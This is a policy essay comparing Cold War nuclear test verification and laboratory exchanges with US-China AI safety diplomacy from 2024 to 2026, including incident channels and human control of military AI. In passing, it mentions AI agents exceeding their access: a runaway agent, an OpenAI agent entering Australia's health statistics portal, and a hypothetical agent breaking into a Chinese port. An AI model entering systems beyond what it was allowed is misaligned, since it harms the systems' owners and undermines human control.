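President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It banned underground nuclear tests of more than 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the head of the American arms control agency had recommended a limit of 75 kilotons, but the defense secretary insisted on at least 150. Both countries said they were observing the limit from 1976. The US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990, partly because some senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough.

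The two governments had expected to check the limit with seismometers, which can record a large underground explosion from thousands of miles away. Analysts estimate its yield, the energy it released, by comparing the strength of the waves with those from earlier explosions of known size:

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + site correction

They work out A and B from the earlier explosions. The site correction accounts for differences in the rock between test sites. Hot rock deep under Nevada weakens the waves, so an explosion there looks smaller than an equally large one in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union had its main test site. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton bomb in Alaska, and the Nevada formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons.

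In 1977 the scientists who reviewed the US Air Force's estimates agreed that those for Soviet tests needed a correction. But they recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, because they wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating any Soviet bomb. This made some tests look too large, and from 1981 to 1990 American governments repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. With the best estimate of the correction, all the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit. AI testers could make a similar mistake if they raised a foreign model's score to allow for weak elicitation and then treated the raised score as a measurement.

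Officials also misunderstood, or misrepresented, the uncertainty. American scientists described their method as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of estimates for a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Pentagon witnesses told Congress that the Soviet Union could therefore test at twice the limit without detection. In fact a 300-kiloton explosion had less than a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 kilotons or less, and it was just as likely to look like more than 600. Analysts could also have combined different types of seismic wave. Three independent methods, each accurate to within a factor of two, would together be accurate to within a factor of:

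2<sup>1/√3</sup> ≈ 1.5

Once analysts removed any constant error in the site correction, 95 percent of their estimates for a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between about 100 and 225 kilotons.

### A cable beside the bomb

President Ronald Reagan wanted to use a method called CORRTEX, which measures an explosion from about ten metres away. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a second hole drilled beside the one that holds the bomb. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up. Instruments at the surface record how quickly the cable shortens, and analysts calculate the yield from the speed of the shock wave and the properties of the rock.

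| | Distant seismometers | CORRTEX |
|---|---|---|
| Stated accuracy | Factor of 2, using one type of wave and a site that American scientists had never calibrated | Factor of 1.3, for explosions above 50 kilotons in familiar rock |
| What the host has to reveal | Nothing, though past yields and rock samples improve the result | The test site, the exact position of the bomb and the rock around it |
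| Use against secret tests | Can detect them | None, because engineers must install the cable beforehand |

A one-metre error in the distance between the bomb and the cable would change CORRTEX's estimate for a 150-kiloton explosion by about 50 kilotons. The estimate also depended on which part of the recording analysts used. For a 62-kiloton test in granite, 4.5 milliseconds of data gave an average estimate of 110 kilotons, while 3.7 milliseconds gave 60. Analysts knew to prefer the shorter stretch only because they had measured similar explosions before. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded in 1988 that CORRTEX would not be significantly more accurate than well-calibrated seismic measurement.

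Some American officials liked CORRTEX because it could not detect secret tests and so was no help in enforcing a complete ban on testing, which the Reagan administration opposed. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, wrote in 1988 that time spent on such methods made it easier to put off demands for a ban. Van der Vink and Paine conclude that the argument about accuracy was largely a way to delay. Both supported a ban, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had set up its own seismic stations in the Soviet Union. But Gaffney was on the other side of the debate, and his account supports theirs.

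### What each side let the other see

American and Soviet scientists compared methods of measuring nuclear explosions in Geneva in July 1986, and formal negotiations began there in November 1987. Soviet officials agreed that year to reconsider their opposition to measurements on their territory if the Americans could show that the method did not reveal how a bomb was built. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* explains that specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories helped the diplomats. The two countries planned one explosion in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, with both sides measuring each. Their foreign ministers signed the agreement in Moscow in May 1988.

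The agreement ran to 105 pages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. Soviet staff began working at the Nevada site in April, and 45 were there by August. They lived in a government settlement and travelled 35 miles into the desert to install their equipment near a bomb buried 2,020 feet down. At Semipalatinsk, American transport aircraft delivered equipment, and the Soviet hosts let the Americans use their own rig to drill a hole to their own specifications.

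Each government also gave the other the yields of five past explosions, along with seismic and geological data and rock samples from its test areas. These helped both sides correct their seismic estimates. The 1974 treaty had provided for such an exchange, but only after ratification, so the lack of data had helped sustain the doubts that delayed ratification.

Both sides relied on rules rather than goodwill. Americans could not enter the fenced Soviet camp in Nevada without an invitation. Another fence, with signs warning that guards could use deadly force, protected the cables that connected the Soviet instruments to the bomb. Each side could search the other's luggage, and in July Soviet inspectors found tools, wire, soil and rock in crates that three Americans had packed. The State Department called it a misunderstanding but did not send the three back for the second test. The experiment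 continued, which suggests that the rules were useful partly because they let both governments deal with a breach without cancelling the experiment.

### An apparent American violation

The Nevada explosion took place on 17 August 1988. The Washington Post reported that CORRTEX had measured it at 155 to 163 kilotons, which would have put the United States over the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismometers far from Nevada had measured 140 kilotons, which was within the limit. Both results could have been sound, because if the true yield was 140 kilotons, a method accurate to within a factor of 1.3 could have given any figure up to about 180.

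The Soviet Union set off its bomb on 14 September. That day, the White House said the experiments had shown that CORRTEX was effective and did not reveal secrets (Reagan Library, 1988). It wanted the Soviet Union to accept routine use of CORRTEX. The American government declined to release the Soviet yield data, although Soviet officials had reportedly agreed to publication, so outside scientists could not use them to compare the two methods.

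In June 1990 the two presidents signed new protocols that allowed both methods. Each country could measure the other's tests on site if they were planned to exceed 50 kilotons, and could also record them with seismic stations on the other's territory. The Senate approved the treaty that September. The Soviet Union conducted its last nuclear test a month later, before the treaty came into force, so the new rules for measuring Soviet explosions were of little use.

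The Center for Nonproliferation Studies credits the experiment with making ratification possible. Van der Vink and Paine would say that adequate methods had existed for years. The experiment may still have been necessary, because it removed an objection that better arguments had not. A joint AI test could likewise settle a dispute about measurement, but it would not persuade a government that did not want limits on its own models.

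### Locks for a rival's weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone without the code from setting off a nuclear weapon. In the early 1960s the United States shared the basic design with the Soviet Union, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans. Bucknall and colleagues write that the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away sensitive information about the weapons.

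The United States refused to help China with permissive action links. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, visited China's nuclear test site in 1982 as a private citizen, and his hosts asked for this help. According to Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Agnew took the request to Washington, where officials refused it, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted. By 1994, Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, and his colleagues suspected that China might have obtained help from Russia instead.

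Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, argues that whether governments share safety technologies with rivals depends on the technology as well as the political drawbacks. A government can pass on a simple device by describing the idea. Later locks on nuclear weapons were more closely tied to the weapon's design, so an American engineer helping a rival would have to know how its weapon worked, and might reveal how American weapons worked. Much of the necessary skill is also tacit, meaning that people learn it by working together and cannot easily write it down. Ding argues that scientists need enough contact to trust each other before they can pass on this skill without giving away secrets. In his account, the United States shared complex technologies with Russia from the mid-1990s but withheld them from China in the 1990s and from Pakistan after its nuclear tests of 1998.

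A filter that blocks dangerous questions before they reach an AI model is like an early nuclear weapon lock, because a developer can explain the principle without saying anything about the model. Training a model to resist misuse is more like a later lock, because it may depend on data and methods that also make the model more capable. Knight and Singer's proposal to discuss only safeguards that work from outside the model therefore fits Ding's account well. But if the most effective safeguards turn out to be inside the model, the United States and China will need experts who already know each other. RAND draws the same lesson from the history of permissive action links and considers it a reason to start talks early.

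### Exchanges with Russian laboratories

American and Soviet weapons scientists who met through the Joint Verification Experiment kept working together after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Viktor Mikhailov, who had led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, became Russia's minister of atomic energy. The American laboratories worked directly with Russian weapons institutes from 1992, mainly to keep nuclear weapons and materials from being stolen or sold during Russia's economic chaos.

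The United States and Russia also rehearsed future inspections. *Lessons Learned from the First U.S./Russian Federation Joint Tabletop Exercise* describes a meeting in the closed Russian city of Snezhinsk in October 1998, where experts acted out an inspection under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear test explosions. They wanted to see how an inspection team would work in practice and to find treaty wording that the two sides read differently.

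The exchanges with Russia had unusual advantages. Both countries had long experience with nuclear weapons (1,054 American tests and 715 Soviet ones), so Hecker describes the work as cooperation between peers. Russia badly needed help, and the United States feared what might happen without it. Even so, the two countries stopped most of the work after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

### Exchanges with Chinese laboratories

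China had conducted only about 45 nuclear tests and had more to learn. Its weapons laboratory, the China Academy of Engineering Physics, invited Hecker and four colleagues to its headquarters in October 1994. The Americans learned more about the Chinese programme than their government had been told before, though their hosts did not mention that China tested a nuclear weapon during the visit. Hecker hoped to begin with basic science, as his laboratory had with the Russians, but American officials feared espionage and limited the exchange to subjects such as preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and keeping track of nuclear material.

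The exchange developed slowly, with workshops beginning in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. In June 1998, American and Chinese experts spent a week in Beijing showing Chinese officials how to combine locks, sensors and record-keeping to protect nuclear material.

Meanwhile, a committee of the US House of Representatives, led by Christopher Cox, was investigating whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its missiles. It widened its inquiry to the weapons laboratories because a Chinese informant had approached the CIA in 1995 with evidence that China had details of the W-88, an advanced American warhead. Its 1999 report, known as the Cox Report, concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American nuclear weapons. China ended its contacts with the American laboratories, and Congress strongly discouraged renewing them.

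An expert panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained classified information by espionage and that this had probably sped up its work. The panel thought China was more likely to have used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It also noted the possible safety benefits of scientific contacts and called for a separate assessment of them. Nobody has publicly shown that the warhead details leaked through the exchange programme. The informant came forward two years before the joint projects began, so those projects could not have been the source, but earlier visits by Chinese scientists are harder to rule out.

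Hecker's own evidence partly supports the critics. He argues that Chinese scientists wanted to learn how American laboratories worked more than they wanted particular secrets, and that China later rebuilt its weapons academy along American lines. That knowledge may have helped China more than a stolen drawing would have. Hecker still thinks the exchanges were worthwhile, because they improved security at Chinese nuclear sites and gave the United States a rare view of the Chinese programme. As a founder of the exchanges he has an interest in defending them, but he is surely right that the United States also lost information when they ended.

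Attempts to restart the exchange failed over the wording of a letter. In 2004 a Chinese general, Qian Shaojun, asked for a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. The official in charge of the American weapons laboratories got agreement in Washington for "legal" but not for "beneficial". Qian insisted on both words, partly because the Cox Report had humiliated Chinese scientists, whose families had begun to suspect them of merely copying others' work.

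Cooperation with China's civilian institutes did recover. The two countries improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, and opened a nuclear security training centre near Beijing in 2016. Official work on nuclear security has since broken down again, though experts from the two countries met at the centre for unofficial talks in July 2026, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit.

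### Power companies after Chernobyl

Power companies, as well as governments, organised nuclear cooperation between rivals. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, companies from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which held its first meeting in Moscow in 1989. In a WANO peer review, engineers from other companies visit a plant, watch the staff at work, interview them and tell the managers what needs to improve. The reviewers keep their findings confidential so that staff will speak openly, and WANO has no legal power to shut a plant.

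Nuclear operators had a strong reason to take part, because an accident at one company's plant could turn the public against all of them. AI developers may come to feel the same way after a serious accident. But American and Chinese AI developers compete for customers around the world, unlike power companies in Ukraine and Ohio. An engineer who spent a week in a rival developer's offices could learn a great deal. Developers might begin with something less revealing, such as reviewing how each other's staff would respond to a runaway agent.

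Private reviews can also miss serious weaknesses. The company that ran the Fukushima plant belonged to WANO, and WANO paid more attention to preparing for severe accidents after the 2011 disaster. Confidential reviews of AI developers would need to supplement government tests, not replace them, because outsiders could not tell whether a developer had acted on the reviewers' advice.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

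A nuclear explosion releases a definite amount of energy, which the testing country can measure from the radioactive debris, without relying on seismic data. Its rival can then use that figure to correct its own seismic estimates. Testers have no such independent figure for an AI model's hacking ability, so if two institutes get the same score, they have shown only that their methods agree. There is also no agreed equivalent for AI of the 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests.

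Governments owned the bombs and the test sites in 1988, so they could promise each other access. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that frontier AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is being developed by private companies with little government oversight.

By 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union had been negotiating about nuclear weapons for decades. They had a hotline, several arms control treaties and officials who had spent their careers on the subject. The United States and China held their first official talks devoted to AI only in May 2024. They also have less time to reach an agreement, because frontier AI models change far more in one year than warheads did in ten. While the superpowers argued about how to estimate the size of nuclear tests from seismic waves, missiles became more accurate, which made very powerful warheads less important. As a result, the limit on test size mattered less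 by the time both countries had ratified it.

Exchanges with China may be easier in one respect for AI than for nuclear technology. Hecker thought nuclear exchanges with China were harder than those with Russia because China was inexperienced and so would gain more. The best Chinese AI models are only months behind the best American ones on hacking tests, so each side would learn something from the other.

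Supporters of cooperation can reply that nuclear rivals also began without trust. The United States shared the idea of permissive action links around the time of the Cuban Missile Crisis. It was still accusing the Soviet Union of breaking the test limit while Soviet scientists were living in Nevada. Yevgeny Avrorin, a Soviet weapons scientist who took part in the 1988 experiment, recalled that the two sides built trust step by step as they worked, so trust was more a result of the experiment than a condition for it.

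The 1988 experiment is good evidence that the United States and China could test together before they trust each other. But it also depended on two leaders who wanted it to succeed, and the Chinese exchange shows how quickly mistrust can end cooperation that lacks such support. Hecker sees similarities between the Cox Report and *Containment Breach*, a recent congressional report that accuses the Energy Department of letting China exploit American research. AI institutes that worked with Chinese partners should expect a similar investigation. They could prepare by keeping a joint record of what each side disclosed and learned, which would provide some evidence if the legality or benefits of the work were later disputed.

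## What the United States and China have agreed since 2024

The United States and China have published no signed agreement on AI, whereas the American and Soviet governments signed a detailed agreement before they measured each other's bombs in 1988. The American and Chinese commitments on AI come from statements that each government issued separately and from remarks by officials, often in television interviews. A separate statement is not legally binding, but one government has approved its wording. An official's remark may express only a hope or one side's impression of a conversation.

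| Date | Occasion | In official statements | Only in officials' remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Talks in Geneva | Both sides discussed AI risks, without a joint statement | – |
| November 2024 | Meeting of Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in Lima | Humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | – |
| May 2026 | Donald Trump's visit to Beijing | The two countries will start an AI dialogue (China's statement) | A "protocol" to keep powerful models from non-state groups |
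| September 2026 | Xi's visit to Washington | An AI dialogue and an incident channel | The channel is for incidents related to national security |
| November 2026 | American speech in New York | – | An exchange of practices for testing models |
| November 2026 | Meeting of Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | AI should stay under human control (China's statement) | Some guardrails, and humans in military decisions |

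### Geneva and Lima

American and Chinese officials held their first government-to-government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They announced no joint projects or rules. The Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Americans complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry, such as controls on chip exports.

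The two governments sent different kinds of delegations. The White House National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American one, which included senior officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one, although other officials usually handle technical negotiations about AI. The Cyberspace Administration and the bodies responsible for science, industry and economic planning supported it. Geopolitechs infers that China saw the talks mainly as a way to steady relations with the United States, much like earlier talks on climate, and that the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risks.

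This difference would have mattered most if the Americans had asked a technical question, such as how China tests models for dangerous knowledge of biology. The diplomats in charge could not have answered it, and the regulators beside them may not have had permission to. The mismatch made a technical exchange harder, but it was still possible because the regulators attended.

The two countries also disagreed about who should make rules for AI. China wanted the United Nations to have the central role and the rules to be based on broad consensus. The United States did not endorse that plan and preferred to talk about building a "global consensus" without promising rules or standards.

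Biden and Xi held their last meeting as presidents in Lima that November. The White House announced that the two sides had affirmed "the need to maintain human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In Geopolitechs' view, this was in practice the first time the two countries' leaders had formally confirmed that AI should not decide on a nuclear strike by itself. The commitment required little of either government, since neither had announced any plan to let AI make that decision. They also left "human control" undefined. An officer with two minutes to approve a launch recommended by an AI system is formally in control, but may have no real chance to question the recommendation.

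### Mythos and the Beijing summit

The Trump administration did not continue the dialogue after taking office in January 2025. A person who had urged the incoming team to do so recalled that its members "didn't seem particularly interested", according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). For more than a year, the two governments' dealings over AI centred on chips and computing power.

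Anthropic introduced its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, which alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, American and Chinese officials quietly discussed reviving talks about an emergency channel. A senior American official told reporters that the White House wanted a line of communication for AI like those it had in many other areas.

Trump came home without a written agreement on AI. He told Fox News that he and Xi had talked about guardrails and that "we want to have some guardrails", but that it was "a little hard" to put them on while the two countries were competing. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more definite. He told CNBC that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting the most powerful models.

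On 19 May a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed only that the two leaders had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House had not yet formally announced the dialogue. Neither government has published a protocol of the kind Bessent described, and it is unclear whether he meant a formal agreement or a list of sensible precautions.

Taken literally, Bessent's aim would also require much more of China than of the United States, because China would have to stop its companies from releasing their most capable models openly. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep that demand out of the talks.

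About a month after the summit, the United States acted alone on Mythos, cutting off foreign access to it through the June export order. Concern about the same model led the administration to seek talks with its main rival and, briefly, to shut out its allies. These responses are compatible, since a government can warn foreigners about a model without letting them use it. But if American officials hesitated to let British experts examine Mythos, they are unlikely to offer Chinese experts access to a similar model soon.

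### Trade officials take over the talks

In July, Reuters reported that the first AI talks under Trump would take place in September, before Xi's visit to Washington (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026). Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York shortly before the visit. Their teams discussed AI during trade consultations and had "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

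Senior economic officials now led both delegations, which removed the most obvious mismatch of 2024. Trade negotiators meet often and have their leaders' attention, so they can put AI on the agenda quickly. But they do not test AI models, and a tariff dispute could interrupt unrelated talks about AI safety.

Bessent said that the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other about AI incidents related to national security. But Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). On 24 September, the morning of his summit with Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", referring to the Department of Justice.

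Hours later, Xi stood beside Trump and called for humans to stay in control of AI. In their talks that day, Xi said that the two countries should play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other, according to *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Sputnik also reported that Trump told Xi that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking and cooperate more. These reported remarks sounded quite different from Trump's post that morning.

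Roytburg sees Trump's public posture and Bessent's diplomacy as not fully consistent. That is fair, but the proposal was easier to reconcile with Trump's views than it might appear, because a warning line between two governments gives no international body power over American companies and does not limit what they may build.

### The September texts side by side

The White House published its account of the summit on 25 September as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua published China's account the next day as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which lists AI seventh of the eight. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' wording on the dialogue and the channel.

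| Subject | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | They "agreed to establish" one for "SI incidents" | They "agree to establish" one for "AI incidents" |
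| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence" | No such agreement, and "AI" throughout |
| Tests of models | Nothing | Nothing |

The two governments' versions are almost identical apart from the name of the technology. The incident channel is the firmest practical commitment in the record because each government told its own public the same thing. If either later denied agreeing to a channel, the other could point to that government's own words. But they agreed only to establish a channel, which is of no use in an emergency until it is set up.

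Bessent had spoken of incidents related to national security, but both texts left out that condition. The channel may therefore be broader than the American proposal, or the negotiators may have postponed deciding whether to include the condition. If an AI agent entered a Chinese health portal, as an OpenAI agent entered Australia's health statistics portal, that would clearly be an AI incident, but officials could argue for days about whether it affected national security.

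Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence". The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the new name, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China politely declined to adopt the name itself. When reporters asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about it on 26 September, a spokesperson replied that China "respects their choice of the term", according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026).

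The difference probably has no practical effect now, since the White House uses the new term for AI in general. It could cause trouble in a detailed agreement, because many researchers reserve "superintelligence" for a future system that far exceeds humans at almost everything. Under that definition, an "SI incident" would not include an agent like those companies already sell getting out of control. The negotiators could avoid the problem by defining the incidents they want to cover and letting each side use its own term for the technology.

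The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to the Chinese text. If a military drone went astray, as in Ruhl's example, officers might use that arrangement instead of the AI channel. Neither government has explained how the two would work together. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) described the summit as having produced no major breakthroughs. But it also quoted Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, who saw the new working-level contacts as an effort to make stable relations last.

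### Bessent's offer to exchange testing practices

In November Bessent went further than the September texts. At a New York dinner for the 60th anniversary of the National Committee on US-China Relations, he said he hoped to build a channel with China for reporting risks and to exchange norms for testing large models. He added that American officials would pursue the subject with China at that month's Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The Chinese news site ifeng reported these remarks in *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026). Bessent also announced that the two countries had launched a new AI dialogue, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

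EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the plan as an exchange of "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models", while ifeng's report used the Chinese word *guifan*, which can mean a standard that people are supposed to follow and is then stronger than a best practice. Translation may explain the difference, but negotiators would need to know whether Bessent was offering to exchange standards or best practices.

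The offer could also involve very little. American officials might exchange NIST's draft guide to measuring uplift, which is already public, for a published Chinese standard. Or, as Knight and Singer recommend, they might explain how CAISI organises its red teams, which would give China information it could not find publicly. Either exchange could help the two countries interpret each other's results.

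There is no sign that China accepted. In a speech at the same dinner, the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, called for cooperation on trade, technology and cultural exchange, but ifeng's account of the speech contains nothing about testing models. For now, the exchange of testing practices is an American proposal that one cabinet member has described in public.

### The Shenzhen meeting

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The measures also covered chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power without importing hardware. Bessent later said Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, the H200, was still the most advanced one China could buy under licence, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters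 report published by AsiaOne.

China had complained about chip controls in Geneva in 2024, and loosening them was among Xi's main requests in September. The timing of the new restrictions shows that the Trump administration did not intend to loosen chip controls in exchange for safety talks. China still came to the meeting and continued to discuss AI, which is mildly encouraging for those who hope to keep AI talks separate from chip controls.

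In Shenzhen, Xi said that the two countries should improve their communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The account mentions neither the AI dialogue nor the incident channel. The dialogue's next exchange was due that month, but there is no public record of a separate session. The governments may have counted their talks in Shenzhen as that exchange.

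Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, gives the phrase as "minimum guardrails", but the difference matters little because nobody has said what the guardrails are. The article also reports that the leaders discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition.

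Trump also warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hold back innovation, as Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports. He has fairly consistently accepted some arrangement with China but rejected worldwide rules. China is pursuing both. In July it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. If the talks with the United States fail, China will still have a forum for promoting its own ideas about AI safety.

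### Humans in military decisions

Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview, he described the agreement more narrowly: "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

Under the broader version, a ship's automatic defences could not fire at an incoming missile unless a sailor took part in the decision. The narrower version would let them fire on their own, and would also allow a swarm of drones to attack targets it had chosen itself, as long as a commander had launched the operation. Military planners in both countries would need to know which version their presidents had agreed to.

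No written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). More than a week later, neither side had explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The White House published the Lima statement of 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. The agreement Bessent described is much broader, but his account is the only source for it.

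Xi's general call for human control of AI is consistent with Bessent's account but does not confirm it. Xi could have meant civilian systems or been repeating a phrase that China had already used in September. The simplest way to confirm Bessent's account would be for a Chinese official to repeat the military commitment in public.

In the same interview, Bessent said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He insisted that the agreement on military decisions had nothing to do with competition. The Chinese officials who would negotiate the details with him may find it harder to separate the agreement from that competition.

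### What the governments have not defined

Neither government has publicly named an office to run the incident channel. If an American agent broke into a Chinese port, as in the invented case, the State Department's duty officer would have no announced counterpart to call. The Treasury Department has led the American side of the talks, but it has no obvious role in an emergency at a port. The governments may have settled some of this privately, but on 12 November, nearly seven weeks after both sides agreed to the channel, EconoTimes described it as still in development.

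The threshold for a warning is just as unclear. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to require one or what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes reported that the channel would cover serious incidents involving each country's own models. That limit leaves out models from third countries and might cause disputes about open-weight models. For example, an American criminal could alter a Chinese model and run it on a server in Brazil. China might no longer consider the result a Chinese model, and might not know about the incident.

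Officials also have not said which bodies would exchange testing practices. CAISI is the natural choice for the United States, but China would have to send both testers and regulators to avoid a problem like the one in Geneva.

Joint testing does not appear in the September texts, the Chinese account of Shenzhen or the reports of Bessent's November speech. The two governments may never have discussed it. An exchange of practices would still make joint testing easier to start, perhaps with parallel tests of an open-weight model.

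Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They also have to complete tariff cuts and deal with an expiring trade truce, which will leave less time for AI.

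## Why these steps are ambitious at the start

On 10 November 2026 the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said that American and Chinese officials had discussed AI safeguards at a technical level. "We don't have anything to announce on it," he added, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). Almost six months had passed since the two presidents agreed to hold a dialogue, which would probably not surprise people who have negotiated with China.

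### A poll of thirteen experts

Kimmel asked two groups which AI safety topics the American and Chinese governments could usefully discuss. Seven respondents were former American officials who had joined official talks with China under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden. The other six take part in Track II dialogues on AI safety. Each person rated twelve topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility (the chance that government talks would make real progress) and value (the topic's importance in reducing serious risks from advanced AI).

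Both the former officials and the Track II participants thought cooperation would be valuable. But the former officials rated only two topics above 50 percent for feasibility: nuclear risk, which Biden and Xi had already addressed, and using new models to find and fix flaws in open-source software. The Track II participants were more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

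Four topics did best when Kimmel combined feasibility with value:

- the use of AI to make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state groups
- nuclear risk

Kimmel suggests starting a working group on the first three, because experts can discuss them in technical terms and the governments' interests generally align. But the former officials gave each of them an even chance or less, so even a well-chosen first topic may fail.

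The poll is too small to show much more than this. Kimmel found the respondents through professional contacts and referrals. In a group of seven, one person changing a rating from 1 to 5 would raise the average by more than half a point. The former officials were all American, so their answers do not show what Chinese negotiators consider feasible. The gap between the groups is probably real, since it runs in the same direction on almost every topic, but either group could be wrong. Former negotiators have seen many talks fail for reasons unrelated to AI. Track II participants know the subject well, but their meetings do not have to produce a text that two governments will accept.

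### Expertise without authority

Asia Society suggests that the "expertise-authority gap" may limit cooperation before mistrust does. In April 2026, for example, the White House removed CAISI's new leader, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic. His experience at a leading developer would have been useful in technical talks. China's Foreign Ministry represents the country abroad but lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the agencies that run AI policy.

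The gap also makes agreements fragile. The channel that opened in Geneva in 2024 did not continue after the American presidency changed hands. Asia Society attributes this mainly to the channel being staffed by generalist diplomats and White House officials. No institution had both the technical knowledge and the authority to keep it going.

The Network's founders did not include China, which MacCarthy and Schonander regret. Membership would have given Chinese testers regular contact with foreign institutes. Asia Society adds that American officials, including those from CAISI, have not engaged seriously with Chinese safety researchers, even at conferences both attended.

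Scientists have made more progress than governments. Andrew Yao, a Chinese winner of the Turing Award, and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University have signed statements with Western colleagues on red lines for AI. Kimmel cites a count of 12 Track II (unofficial) dialogues between China and the West, and wants governments to draw on such experts but make the decisions themselves. MacCarthy and Schonander propose that each side send technical experts from its own agencies alongside senior officials.

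Asia Society hopes that the dialogue will push both governments to create the institutions they lack. The United States and the Soviet Union set some precedent for this when they created their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers because they had agreed to exchange notices. But each government still has to decide which agency will be responsible.

### Companies and the law

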